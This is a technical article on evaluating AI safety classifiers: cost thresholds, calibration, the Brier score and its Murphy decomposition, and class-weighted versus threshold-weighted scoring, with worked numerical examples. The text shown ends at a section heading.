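# Cost-Weighted Brier Scores and the Murphy Decomposition for AI Safety Classifiers

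## Safety classifiers, thresholds and the cost of a missed harm

A safety classifier is a program that estimates the probability that a message to an AI system, or the system's reply, is harmful. Companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and use the estimates to decide what to block. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how good the estimates are by taking the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. A cost-weighted Brier score weights that average so that more damaging errors count more. The Murphy decomposition splits a Brier score into parts that measure different qualities of the classifier.

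A classifier can let a harmful message through, which is a miss (a false negative), or flag a harmless one, which is a false alarm (a false positive). The two errors rarely have the same cost. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its biology classifier diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An update in August cut the diversions by about 85%. Anthropic takes the same approach to cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic does not quantify this trade-off in either post. The cost ratio would do so by dividing the cost of one miss by the cost of one false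 alarm.

### Where a guard's probability comes from

Many recent safety classifiers are themselves large language models (LLMs), trained further to answer one question about a message. Researchers call them guards. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a number, the logit, for every token it could write next. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built a guard at Meta that receives a list of prohibited categories and a conversation, and begins its answer with the single token "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first token serves as the score. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write out the usual calculation:

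p = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe))]

Here z(unsafe) and z(safe) are the two logits. The calculation drops every other token and rescales the probabilities of these two to sum to one, so only the difference between the logits matters. Equal logits give a score of 0.5. If the "safe" logit is ahead by 3.5, the score is 0.03, and a lead of 4.6 gives 0.01.

Other guards calculate the score differently. *ShieldGemma* (Google, 2024) uses "Yes" and "No" and adds two adjustable constants: a temperature, which divides the log-likelihoods before the calculation, and a smoothing constant, which pulls the result towards 0.5. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the variants of "Yes" among the most likely tokens, and does the same for "No", since a model may divide its answer between spellings. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gets probabilities out of general-purpose models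 by asking them to choose between (A) flag and (B) do not flag, then comparing the probabilities of the two letters. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) replaces answer tokens with a small output layer that turns the guard's internal summary of the request and response directly into a number between 0 and 1.

A score between 0 and 1 is not automatically a trustworthy probability of harm, because the temperature setting can change the score without changing the ranking of messages or what the model has learned about them. With no smoothing, a message that scores 0.03 at temperature 1 scores about 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and 0.15 at temperature 2.

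### The cost threshold

A guard flags a message when its score reaches a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold means stricter enforcement. The usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, reports results across the whole range of thresholds using F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful messages caught. F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B. But F1 doesn't account for the costs of missed harms and false alarms, so the threshold that maximizes it may not be the best one either.

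Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, finds the right place by comparing expected costs. Count one false alarm as a cost of 1 and one miss as a cost of k, so that k is the cost ratio, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − p. Passing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of passing is kp. The two are equal when

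1 − p = kp, which gives p = 1/(1 + k).

This value is the cost threshold, c. Flagging has the lower expected cost when the probability of harm is above c, and passing does when it is below. A cost ratio of 1 gives c = 0.5, a ratio of 10 gives 1/11 (about 0.09), and a ratio of 99 gives 0.01. Elkan points out that the best action can therefore be the one that suits the less likely case. For example, a bank may rightly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With a cost ratio of 99, an operator should flag a message that is 97% likely to be harmless.

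In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful, so the prevalence, or share of harmful messages, is 1%. A guard sorts the messages into three score groups: 9,000 messages, of which 9 are harmful; 900, of which 27 are harmful; and 100, of which 64 are harmful. It gives each message a probability of harm equal to the harmful share of its group, which is 0.001, 0.03 and 0.64 respectively.

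| Cost ratio | Cost threshold | Groups flagged | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Total cost with threshold left at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | top | 36 | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| 10 | 0.09 | top | 36 | 36 | 396 | 396 |
| 99 | 0.01 | top and middle | 9 | 909 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 10 changes no decision here, because no group has a score between 0.09 and 0.5. The middle group holds about 32 harmless messages for each harmful one, so flagging it lowers the total cost once a miss costs more than about 32 false alarms. At a ratio of 99, the lower threshold adds 873 false alarms, prevents 27 misses and halves the total cost.

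A single cost ratio is a simplification. Correct flags can have a cost too, such as a reviewer's time. Only differences in cost affect the decision, so the rule still holds if k is the extra cost of passing a harmful message instead of flagging it, divided by the extra cost of flagging a harmless message instead of passing it. Costs that vary from message to message are harder to handle. In Elkan's card example, a missed fraud costs the bank the amount of the transaction. Safety classifiers have the same problem, since a missed insult and a missed request for help with a weapon each count as one miss even though the harm differs.

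### Calibration and detection ability

The derivation treats p as a frequency. If an operator lets through a hundred messages scored 0.03, about three should be harmful. A classifier for which this holds at every score is calibrated. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of those occasions (53%), so these forecasts were slightly too low. No single forecast could have revealed this, because calibration is a property of a long run of cases.

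*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the cost-threshold rule as a theorem that assumes the classifier's scores are calibrated. In the example traffic, miscalibration can raise the total cost. Suppose the guard keeps the same three groups but gives them more extreme scores of 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.90. With a cost ratio of 99, the threshold is still 0.01, so the middle group now falls below it. The guard lets through 27 more harmful messages, and the total cost rises from 1,800 to 3,600. If the scores were instead too high, at 0.02, 0.20 and 0.90, the guard would flag all 10,000 messages, at a total cost of 9,900.

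An operator could fix the guard with the extreme scores by lowering its threshold to 0.001, because its scores still separate the same groups of cases. But finding that threshold takes labelled data, and Silva Filho and colleagues note that the operator has to search again whenever the balance of harmful and harmless cases changes. With calibrated scores, the operator only has to change c when the cost ratio changes.

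Calibration is separate from detection ability, which is the capacity to give harmful messages higher scores than harmless ones. A classifier that gives every message a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated on the example traffic, since 1% of the messages are harmful, but it has no detection ability. Its operator can only flag everything or nothing, and with a cost ratio of 99 either choice costs 9,900. The guard that outputs 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.90 has the opposite problem, because its scores are very informative about which messages are harmful but wrong as probabilities.

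The usual measure of detection ability is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The constant classifier has an AUC of 0.5. The three-group guard has an AUC of 0.94 with both its calibrated scores and its extreme ones, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

Most work on guards measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the guard gives to its own verdict. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. The constant classifier has an ECE of zero. The guard with the extreme scores has an ECE of only about 0.006, yet its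 miscalibration doubles the cost of running it. ECE does not account for where the cost threshold lies.

Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that one strong guard, Qwen3Guard, ranks unsafe examples well but has a high ECE. In Hu's comparison, the ranked model with the lowest ECE missed 54% of harmful items.

### The Brier score

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The AUC does not measure calibration, and the ECE is zero, its best value, for a classifier that gives every message the prevalence as its score. The Brier score for one message is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it is not. The score for a set of messages is the mean of these values, and lower is better. A harmful message scored 0.03 adds 0.94 to the sum, while a harmless message with the same score adds 0.0009.

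A forecaster cannot expect to improve this score by misstating a probability. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability, and strictly proper if any other stated probability gives a worse expected value. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and McCarthy's 1956 paper with the first clear statement of the general condition.

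For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let r be the true probability that a message is harmful and p the stated one. With probability r the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − r it is p², so the expected score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term r(1 − r) does not depend on the classifier's output, p. The term (p − r)² is zero when p = r and positive otherwise, so the expected Brier score is lowest only when the classifier outputs the true probability.

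Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, the expected score is r + p(1 − 2r). When r is below one half, this is lowest at p = 0. For the middle group, where 3% of messages are harmful, a developer who selected classifiers by this score would favour one that called every message certainly safe. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because probabilities of 0.03 and 0.49 score equally well for the middle group.

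However, strict propriety does not make a score sensitive to costs. On the example traffic, the guard's Brier score is 0.00582 with its calibrated probabilities and 0.00656 with the extreme ones. By the formula above, each group contributes to this increase in proportion to its size times (p − r)². About 92% of the increase comes from the top group, where the guard's probability is 0.90 and the true share is 0.64. With a cost ratio of 99, that error adds no cost because the operator flags those messages either way. All of the extra cost comes from the middle group, where the guard's probability is 0.005 and the true share is 0.03, but this group accounts for only 8% of the increase in the score.

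A score suited to this operator would put far more weight on the middle group. Can such a score weight misses by their cost and still measure calibration? The Murphy decomposition divides the ordinary Brier score into terms for miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Once the score includes costs, can an evaluator still read those terms separately, one as a measure of calibration and another as a measure of detection?

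## How the Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score

The decomposition comes from weather forecasting. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits the meteorologist Sanders with what was apparently the first split of the Brier score. In 1963 Sanders divided it into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecasts sort the occasions. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the sorting part again, giving the three terms researchers use today: reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Miscalibration" is a clearer name for the reliability term, because a larger value means a less reliable forecast.

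### Deriving the identity

The Murphy decomposition groups messages by their score p. Let r be the harmful share of a group and π the prevalence. E is the average over all messages, so a group of 9,000 counts ten times as much as a group of 900.

The algebra that proved the Brier score proper applies to each group, so the group's mean penalty is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). Averaging over the groups gives

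Brier = E(p − r)² + E[r(1 − r)].

This is Sanders's split. To get from there to Murphy's, note that the average of r over all messages is π, because the harmful messages in the groups add up to all the harmful messages. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so E(r − π)² = E(r²) − π². Then

E[r(1 − r)] = π − E(r²) = π(1 − π) − E(r − π)².

Substituting this into Sanders's split gives Murphy's identity:

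Brier = E(p − r)² − E(r − π)² + π(1 − π)

or, in words, miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) starts from single messages instead, which makes it easier to see why the decomposition has no remainder. The proof writes the error on one message, y − p, as (y − r) + (r − p). Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, 2(y − r)(r − p). Within a group, r − p is constant and the deviations y − r sum to zero, because r is the group's average y. The cross terms therefore sum to zero in every group, whatever value of p the classifier gave it. In the middle group of the example traffic, for instance, 27 harmful messages deviate by 0.97 each and 873 harmless ones by −0.03 each, for totals of 26.19 and −26.19.

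The identity is exact for any set of messages, but it is useful to an evaluator only if messages share scores. Prati and Johari point out that if every score is different, each message forms its own group and r is 0 or 1. Miscalibration then equals the Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty. Guards compute their scores from continuous logits, so an evaluator usually has to pool similar scores or fit a curve to them for the terms to be useful.

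### The terms on the example traffic

Uncertainty depends only on the prevalence of harmful messages in the traffic, not on the classifier or on how ambiguous the messages are. It equals the Brier score of a classifier that gives every message a score equal to the prevalence, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half the messages are harmful. On the example traffic, every classifier has an uncertainty term of 0.0099, and a perfect classifier would also have a resolution term of 0.0099, which cancels it.

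Resolution lowers the Brier score. It is zero when every group has the same harmful share, because the classifier's scores then don't help identify which messages are riskier than average. It reaches its maximum, the uncertainty term, when each group is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Miscalibration raises the Brier score by the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the harmful share r in each group. It is zero only if p = r in every group.

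Three classifiers sort the example traffic into the same groups of 9,000, 900 and 100 messages and differ only in the probabilities they assign. Classifier A assigns the groups their true rates of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.64. Classifier B assigns 0.005 to the middle group and otherwise matches A. Classifier C assigns 0.95 to the top group and otherwise matches A.

The prevalence is 0.01 for all of them, and so are the groups' harmful shares, which fixes two of the terms:

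Uncertainty = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

Resolution = 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01)² + 0.09 × (0.03 − 0.01)² + 0.01 × (0.64 − 0.01)²
= 0.000073 + 0.000036 + 0.003969 = 0.004078

A has no miscalibration. B and C each have one wrong group:

Miscalibration of B = 0.09 × (0.005 − 0.03)² = 0.000056

Miscalibration of C = 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.64)² = 0.000961

| Classifier | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
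|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001, 0.03, 0.64 | 0 | 0.00408 | 0.0099 | 0.00582 |
| B | 0.001, 0.005, 0.64 | 0.000056 | 0.00408 | 0.0099 | 0.00588 |
| C | 0.001, 0.03, 0.95 | 0.00096 | 0.00408 | 0.0099 | 0.00678 |

Resolution cancels about 41% of the uncertainty. The top group, which holds 1% of the messages, contributes 97% of the resolution, and the middle group contributes less than 1%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution is the variance of the recalibrated probabilities r and describes it as a single summary of their distribution. Because variance squares each distance from the average, which here is the 1% prevalence, the top group at 64% contributes far more than the middle group at 3%, even though the middle group holds more than a quarter of the harmful messages.

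### Relabelling and recalibration

Classifiers A, B and C have the same resolution because they form the same groups. Any one-to-one relabelling of scores, such as adjusting a guard's temperature, also preserves resolution. Suppose an engineer replaces every score p with g(p), where g never gives two different scores the same new value. Two messages then share a new score only if they shared the old one, so each group contains the same messages and has the same size and harmful share. Resolution depends only on the sizes, the harmful shares and the prevalence, so it cannot change, and any change in the Brier score is a change in miscalibration.

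The new labels don't have to make sense. Yates gives the example of an analyst who forecasts an even tenth (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) for every day the Dow Jones average rises and an odd tenth for every other day. These forecasts have perfect resolution, even though they are absurd. Prati and Johari give a more extreme example, a classifier that assigns 0 to every positive case and 1 to every negative one. It also has the largest possible resolution, but its miscalibration is 1 and its Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

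Resolution can fall when a relabelling merges groups. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that no function of a score can have more resolution than the score itself. If an engineer gives the two lower groups of the example traffic the same score, they become one group of 9,900 messages with 36 harmful ones, a rate of 0.0036. Resolution drops from 0.00408 to 0.00401, a loss of under 2%. But the total cost doubles for an operator with a cost ratio of 99, because the merged group falls below the cost threshold and the operator passes all of it.

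Attempts to improve calibration can do this kind of damage on a larger scale. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined histogram binning, which replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Earlier work had found that one version of it gave the best calibration error on standard image-recognition tests. Averaged over seven image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 data set, that version cut miscalibration from 0.00063 to 0.00009. But resolution fell from 0.083 to 0.072, and the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.0078 to 0.0183. Evaluators who looked only at the calibration error would have chosen this version, even though it lowered average accuracy from 95% to 89%.

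Recalibration does no such harm if the engineer knows the true rate r for each score p and replaces p with r. All messages that now carry a value v come from groups in which a share v was harmful, so a share v of them is harmful and the miscalibration term is zero. Groups merge only if they had the same harmful share, so each message keeps the same r and resolution doesn't change.

Sanders's split gives a Brier score of E[r(1 − r)] plus the mean squared distance between r and whatever number an engineer assigns to each group. This is lowest when that number is r. Replacing p by r therefore turns both B and C into A, with a score of 0.00582. To score lower than that, the classifier would have to sort the messages differently.

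The separation works in one direction only. An engineer can change miscalibration and leave resolution alone, but a change in how the classifier sorts messages will usually change both. Yates writes the miscalibration term out in full and shows that it contains the resolution term:

E(p − r)² = (mean of p − π)² + variance of p − 2 × covariance of p and y + resolution.

For this reason Yates calls the two "algebraically confounded". Suppose a retrained version of A keeps the same group sizes and probabilities but moves 16 harmful messages from the middle group to the top group and 16 harmless ones from the top group to the middle. The top group now has 80 harmful messages and the middle group 11. Resolution rises from 0.00408 to 0.00631, and the Brier score improves to 0.00387. Miscalibration also rises, from zero to 0.00028, because the classifier still assigns 0.64 to a group that is 80%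 harmful. An evaluator who saw only the miscalibration term would think retraining had made the classifier worse.

### Why a Brier score alone does not measure calibration

The constant classifier, which scores every message 0.01, is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099. C is badly calibrated in its top group but has a better Brier score, 0.00678, because its resolution more than makes up for its miscalibration. Bröcker concludes that nothing general can be said about how a score will rank unreliable forecasts, since one forecaster's poor calibration may outweigh another's poor resolution, or the reverse. An evaluator who wants to measure calibration has to decompose the score, because proper scores cannot measure the degree of calibration directly (Silva Filho et al.).

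The uncertainty term causes a different problem when two classifiers face different traffic. Yates imagines two diagnosticians. The first has a Brier score of 0.13, and 10% of their patients had the disease. The second has a score of 0.23, and 45% of their patients had it. The uncertainty terms are therefore 0.09 and 0.2475, and subtracting them from the scores leaves 0.04 and −0.0175. Lower is better, so the second diagnostician was more skilful despite having the higher Brier score. The first did worse than someone who had told every patient "10%". The same mistake is easy to make with safety classifiers, because harmful messages are rare in most traffic. If 1% of messages are harmful, a useless classifier that gives every message a 1% probability of being harmful has a Brier score of 0.0099.

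Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that evaluators should not use calibration alone to identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration part of the score arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score because it also measures how well the forecaster sorts cases. For an operator who has to repair a classifier, the separate terms are more useful than the total. Relabelling its scores can remove miscalibration and requires only some labelled data, but poor resolution calls for a better classifier.

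### The two-term split

Machine-learning papers still use Sanders's version of the decomposition, often calling its parts calibration loss and refinement loss. Refinement loss is E[r(1 − r)], which equals uncertainty minus resolution, so it is 0.00582 for A, B and C. On a fixed set of messages, the uncertainty term is the same for every classifier, so ranking by refinement loss gives the same order as ranking by resolution. Across data sets, uncertainty can differ, so the two rankings can disagree. In older literature, "resolution" may mean refinement loss, where lower is better, because Sanders used the word that way.

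The term refinement comes from *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983), which defines it without reference to any score. If forecasters A and B are both well calibrated, A is at least as refined as B when someone who saw only A's probabilities could statistically imitate B's by adding randomness. The least refined forecaster always states the base rate, which anyone can imitate, and the most refined states only 0 or 1 and is always right. Many pairs between these extremes cannot be ranked, because neither forecaster's probabilities are enough to imitate the other's.

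Refinement loss reflects both the classifier's failure to separate cases and the difficulty of the task. In a ten-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues, where the true probabilities are known, the Brier score of 0.71 splits into a calibration loss of 0.19 and a refinement loss of 0.52. The best possible model with the same input features would still have a loss of 0.45, so only 0.07 of the refinement loss comes from the model's failure to separate cases that its inputs distinguish. Nobody knows this minimum loss for a guard. Some messages, such as a chemistry question from an unidentified user, may be ambiguous to any classifier that sees only the text.

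### Other proper scores

DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every proper score for yes-or-no events, not just the Brier score, divides into a calibration part and a refinement part. Bröcker extended the result to events with any finite number of outcomes and wrote it in Murphy's three-term form.

The proof follows the one for the Brier score, with a general penalty S(p, y) in place of (p − y)². Let s(p, r) be the expected penalty for stating p when the true rate is r:

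s(p, r) = r S(p, 1) + (1 − r) S(p, 0).

The entropy e(r) = s(r, r) is the expected penalty for stating the true rate. The divergence d(p, r) = s(p, r) − e(r) is the extra penalty for stating p instead. If the score is strictly proper, the divergence is zero when p = r and positive otherwise. By definition a group's mean penalty is d(p, r) + e(r), and averaging over groups gives the two-term split. For the remaining step, consider a classifier that states π for every message. Its average penalty is E[s(π, r)]. Since s is linear in r and r averages π, this equals s(π, π), or e(π). The average of d(π, r) is therefore e(π) − E[e(r)], and so

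average score = E[d(p, r)] − E[d(π, r)] + e(π).

These terms are again miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the Brier score, d(p, r) = (p − r)² and e(r) = r(1 − r), which gives Murphy's identity. Resolution is still invariant, because E[d(π, r)] depends only on the groups' sizes and the share of each group that is harmful. Recalibration still removes the miscalibration term, because d(r, r) = 0. Resin adds that a calibration error equals the miscalibration term when it measures distance by the score's own divergence. The ECE uses absolute differences, which are not the divergence of any proper score, so it cannot be a term in such a split.

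*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) explains the terms more simply, using the scores of three forecasts: the classifier's own probabilities, the recalibrated probabilities, and the constant prevalence. Miscalibration is how much worse the classifier scores than its recalibrated version. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated version scores than the constant, and uncertainty is the constant's score. For C, miscalibration is 0.00678 − 0.00582 = 0.00096 and resolution is 0.0099 − 0.00582 = 0.00408, as before.

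This reading needs no formula for the divergence, so it works for any score that an evaluator can compute. It also shows that the evaluator chooses both the reference forecast and the recalibration method. The evaluator can replace the constant forecast with a more demanding reference, which for a guard might be the filter that an operator already has. A better reference lowers the uncertainty and resolution terms but does not change miscalibration. The recalibration method affects both miscalibration and resolution. Siegert compared two methods on 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Recalibration by observed frequencies in five bins gave a miscalibration of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125. Logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve, gave 0.010 and 0.113.

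The choice of score affects how serious each error appears. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes a classifier by −ln p for a harmful message and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. Its divergence is

d(p, r) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)].

On the example traffic, the logarithmic score gives an uncertainty of 0.0560 and a resolution of 0.0302 for each of A, B and C. Miscalibration is 0 for A, 0.0026 for B and 0.0046 for C. C's miscalibration is therefore less than twice B's, compared with 17 times under the Brier score, because the logarithmic score treats the step from 3% to 0.5% as a sixfold error rather than a gap of 0.025.

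With a cost ratio of 99, even the logarithmic score ranks B ahead of C, although B costs the operator more. B passes the middle group and costs 3,600, while C costs 1,800, the same as A. A score that reflected these costs would have to penalize B's error more heavily than C's. If such a score is also strictly proper, it splits into the same three terms, by Bröcker's result.

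## Two ways to make a miss count for more

The most obvious way to make a miss count for more is class weighting, which multiplies the penalty on harmful messages by a constant. But the resulting score is no longer proper, meaning that a developer can improve a calibrated classifier's expected score by inflating its probabilities. Threshold weighting avoids this problem. It adds up the losses operators would incur if they acted on the classifier's probabilities, giving more weight to operators for whom a miss does more harm.

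### Class weighting

Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, attribute the class-weighted version of the score to a 2008 paper by Gerds and colleagues. Its penalty for one message is

w₁y(1 − p)² + w₀(1 − y)p².

The first term applies to harmful messages and the second to harmless ones. With w₁ = 99 and w₀ = 1, an error on a harmful message counts 99 times as much as an equally large error on a harmless one, which seems to be what the operator wants.

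To find the forecast that this score rewards, suppose a message has a true risk r. The expected penalty is w₁r(1 − p)² + w₀(1 − r)p². Its derivative with respect to p is zero when w₁r(1 − p) = w₀(1 − r)p, so the expected penalty is lowest at

p* = w₁r / [w₁r + w₀(1 − r)].

Unless r is 0 or 1, this equals r only when the two weights are equal. With weights of 99 and 1, the best scores for true risks of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.64 are about 0.09, 0.75 and 0.994. Suppose classifier D forms the same groups as A but gives them these inflated scores. On the example traffic, D has a class-weighted score of 0.150 and A has 0.424, which is almost three times as bad even though A gives the correct risk in every group. C also beats A, with 0.345, because it overstates the risk in the top group and the weights favour overstatement. Under the ordinary Brier score, D gets 0.061, about six times as bad as a classifier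 that always outputs 1%.

The distortion is easier to see in odds:

p*/(1 − p*) = (w₁/w₀) × r/(1 − r).

The weights multiply the odds of harm by 99. For a guard that computes its score from two logits, this is the same as adding ln 99, or about 4.6, to the "unsafe" logit. The order of the messages stays the same, and D's score passes 0.5 exactly when the true risk passes 0.01, so an operator who flags at 0.5 would make the right decisions. If the operator instead treated D's scores as probabilities and flagged at 0.01, all 10,000 messages would be flagged, at a cost of 9,900, because this applies the cost ratio twice, in both the scores and the threshold.

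D is calibrated to traffic in which half the messages are harmful. If every harmful message in the example arrived 99 times, the 100 harmful messages would become 9,900, as many as the harmless ones. The harmful share would then be 9% in the lowest group (891 of 9,882), 75% in the middle group (2,673 of 3,546), and 99.4% in the top group (6,336 of 6,372), which are the scores D gives. A class-weighted score therefore rewards calibration to a population with far more harm than the operator will see.

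Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove that p* has the same formula if a developer attaches class weights to any other differentiable, strictly proper score. They also tested the formula on neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The data set has 112,120 images, fewer than 2% of them positive, and the networks trained with 50%, 90% or 99% of the weight on the positive class. Only the equally weighted networks gave calibrated scores. The others overstated the risk by close to the amount that the formula predicts, and inverting the formula made their scores calibrated again. For weights of 99 and 1 the inverse is

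r = p*/(99 − 98p*),

which turns D's 0.75 back into 0.03. Class weights in training therefore need not do lasting damage, provided that the developer knows what they were and undoes them. The correction assumes that the network really has minimized its weighted loss, however. Caplin and colleagues averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image to remove the noise of training, and a single guard may not follow the formula so closely.

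Using class weights in evaluation is harder to defend. One common form is the balanced Brier score, which averages the mean penalty on harmful messages and the mean penalty on harmless ones. At a prevalence of 1%, this is the same as giving each harmful message 99 times the weight of a harmless one. Prati and Johari show that such a score doesn't change with prevalence, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. This helps an evaluator compare results across test sets with different shares of harmful messages, but it doesn't make the score proper.

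*A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) illustrates the risk. It recommends the balanced score for data in which one class is rare, and reports that a model fitted with class weights does much better on it than an unweighted model (0.17 against 0.28). But the weighted model does worse on the ordinary Brier score (0.18 against 0.09) and predicts the overall class proportions less accurately (mean squared error of 0.11 against 0.02). The balanced score favours the same distortion that the class weights put into the model, so the improvement is weak evidence that the weighted model is better. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical prediction models, found that weighting positive cases more heavily lowered the Brier loss on those cases but raised it on negative cases and overall. It concludes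 that reweighting mostly moves calibration error from one class to the other.

### Severity weights and other weights on cases

Weighting individual messages doesn't change the best forecast if the weight v depends only on something the evaluator knows before learning the outcome, such as which product the message came from. The expected penalty is then v[(p − r)² + r(1 − r)], which is still lowest at p = r. If the weight depends on the outcome, harmful and harmless messages with the same features have different multipliers, and the expected penalty is generally no longer lowest at p = r. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) credits Gneiting and Ranjan with showing in 2011 that such weights are unsuitable for evaluating forecasts.

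This rules out multiplying the penalty on each harmful message by the severity of the harm, which an evaluator might do to make a missed request for help with a weapon count for more than a missed insult. Harmless messages would keep a weight of 1. If a fraction r of the messages in a group are harmful, with a mean severity of m, the best score for the group is mr/(mr + 1 − r). For a group that is 3% harmful, the best score is 0.24 if the mean severity is 10 and 0.90 if it is 300. The score combines the probability of harm with its severity, and nobody can recover the probability without knowing m.

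Weighting by topic avoids the distortion if the evaluator assigns topics without looking at the harm labels and gives the harmful and harmless messages on a topic the same weight. Giving weapons messages a higher weight then makes all errors on them count for more, but it doesn't change the balance between misses and false alarms within the topic. Changing that balance requires lower cost thresholds for weapons messages, which threshold weighting allows.

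Weights that depend on the classifier's own score also fail. Suppose an evaluator multiplies each penalty by p to concentrate on messages that look risky. The penalty p(p − y)² is zero whenever p is zero, so a classifier that assigns p = 0 to every message gets a perfect result. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* proves a more general version of this failure and explains that such weights in effect evaluate each classifier on a different population, so two classifiers' results are no longer comparable.

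The Murphy decomposition still works with weights that are known beforehand. *Decomposition of the Brier score for weighted forecast‐verification pairs* (Young, 2010) derives a version for weather forecasts on a map grid, where points represent different areas and so need different weights. The algebra uses only averages, so weighted averages can replace ordinary ones throughout. The size of a group becomes its share of the total weight, and r and π become weighted shares of harmful messages. When Young weighted a set of seasonal forecasts by area, the Brier score and the reliability term both improved, as expected, because the weighting favours the tropics, where the weather is generally easier to predict.

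A classifier is then calibrated if its scores match the weighted frequencies, which may differ from the plain ones. Suppose half of the 900 messages in the middle group come from a product where 4% are harmful and half from one where 2% are. If messages from the first product have ten times the weight of messages from the second, the weighted share of harmful messages is 3.8%, so a score of 0.03 is slightly too low.

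### The cost at one threshold

Threshold weighting starts from the operator's decision. For an operator with cost threshold c, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c. The ratio of the two is (1 − c)/c, which is the cost ratio that belongs to that threshold. The average loss is

L(c) = c × (false alarms / messages) + (1 − c) × (misses / messages).

At a threshold of 0.01, A makes 909 false alarms and 9 misses in 10,000 messages, so its loss is 0.01 × 0.0909 + 0.99 × 0.0009 = 0.0018. Dividing by c and multiplying by 10,000 converts this back to the cost of 1,800 false-alarm units. That is 82% less than the cost of flagging everything or flagging nothing, which are both 9,900 only because the cost threshold happens to equal the prevalence.

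Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, apply the same loss to a system that either sends an AI's answer to a human reviewer or releases it. They simulated several formulas for combining two estimates of the probability that the answer is faulty. At a threshold of 0.5, four of the formulas, including the simple average and the correct formula, had the same loss to four decimal places. At 0.2, the simple average had a loss of 0.182 per answer, while the correct formula had a loss of 0.165.

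In medicine, the usual measure of a prediction model's value at one threshold is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006:

NB(c) = (harmful messages flagged / messages) − [c/(1 − c)] × (false alarms / messages).

Net benefit expresses the result in caught harmful messages. At a threshold of 0.01, A catches 91 harmful messages and makes 909 false alarms, which cancel 909/99 = 9.2 of them. Its net benefit is therefore 81.8 messages per 10,000, or 0.0082. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both have a net benefit of zero. Flores and colleagues show that

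NB(c) = π − L(c)/(1 − c).

At any one threshold, the loss and the net benefit therefore rank classifiers the same way. Their averages over several thresholds can rank classifiers differently, because dividing by 1 − c gives more weight to high thresholds. This division has little effect when all the thresholds are close to zero, as they are when a miss counts for far more than a false alarm.

### From one threshold to a score

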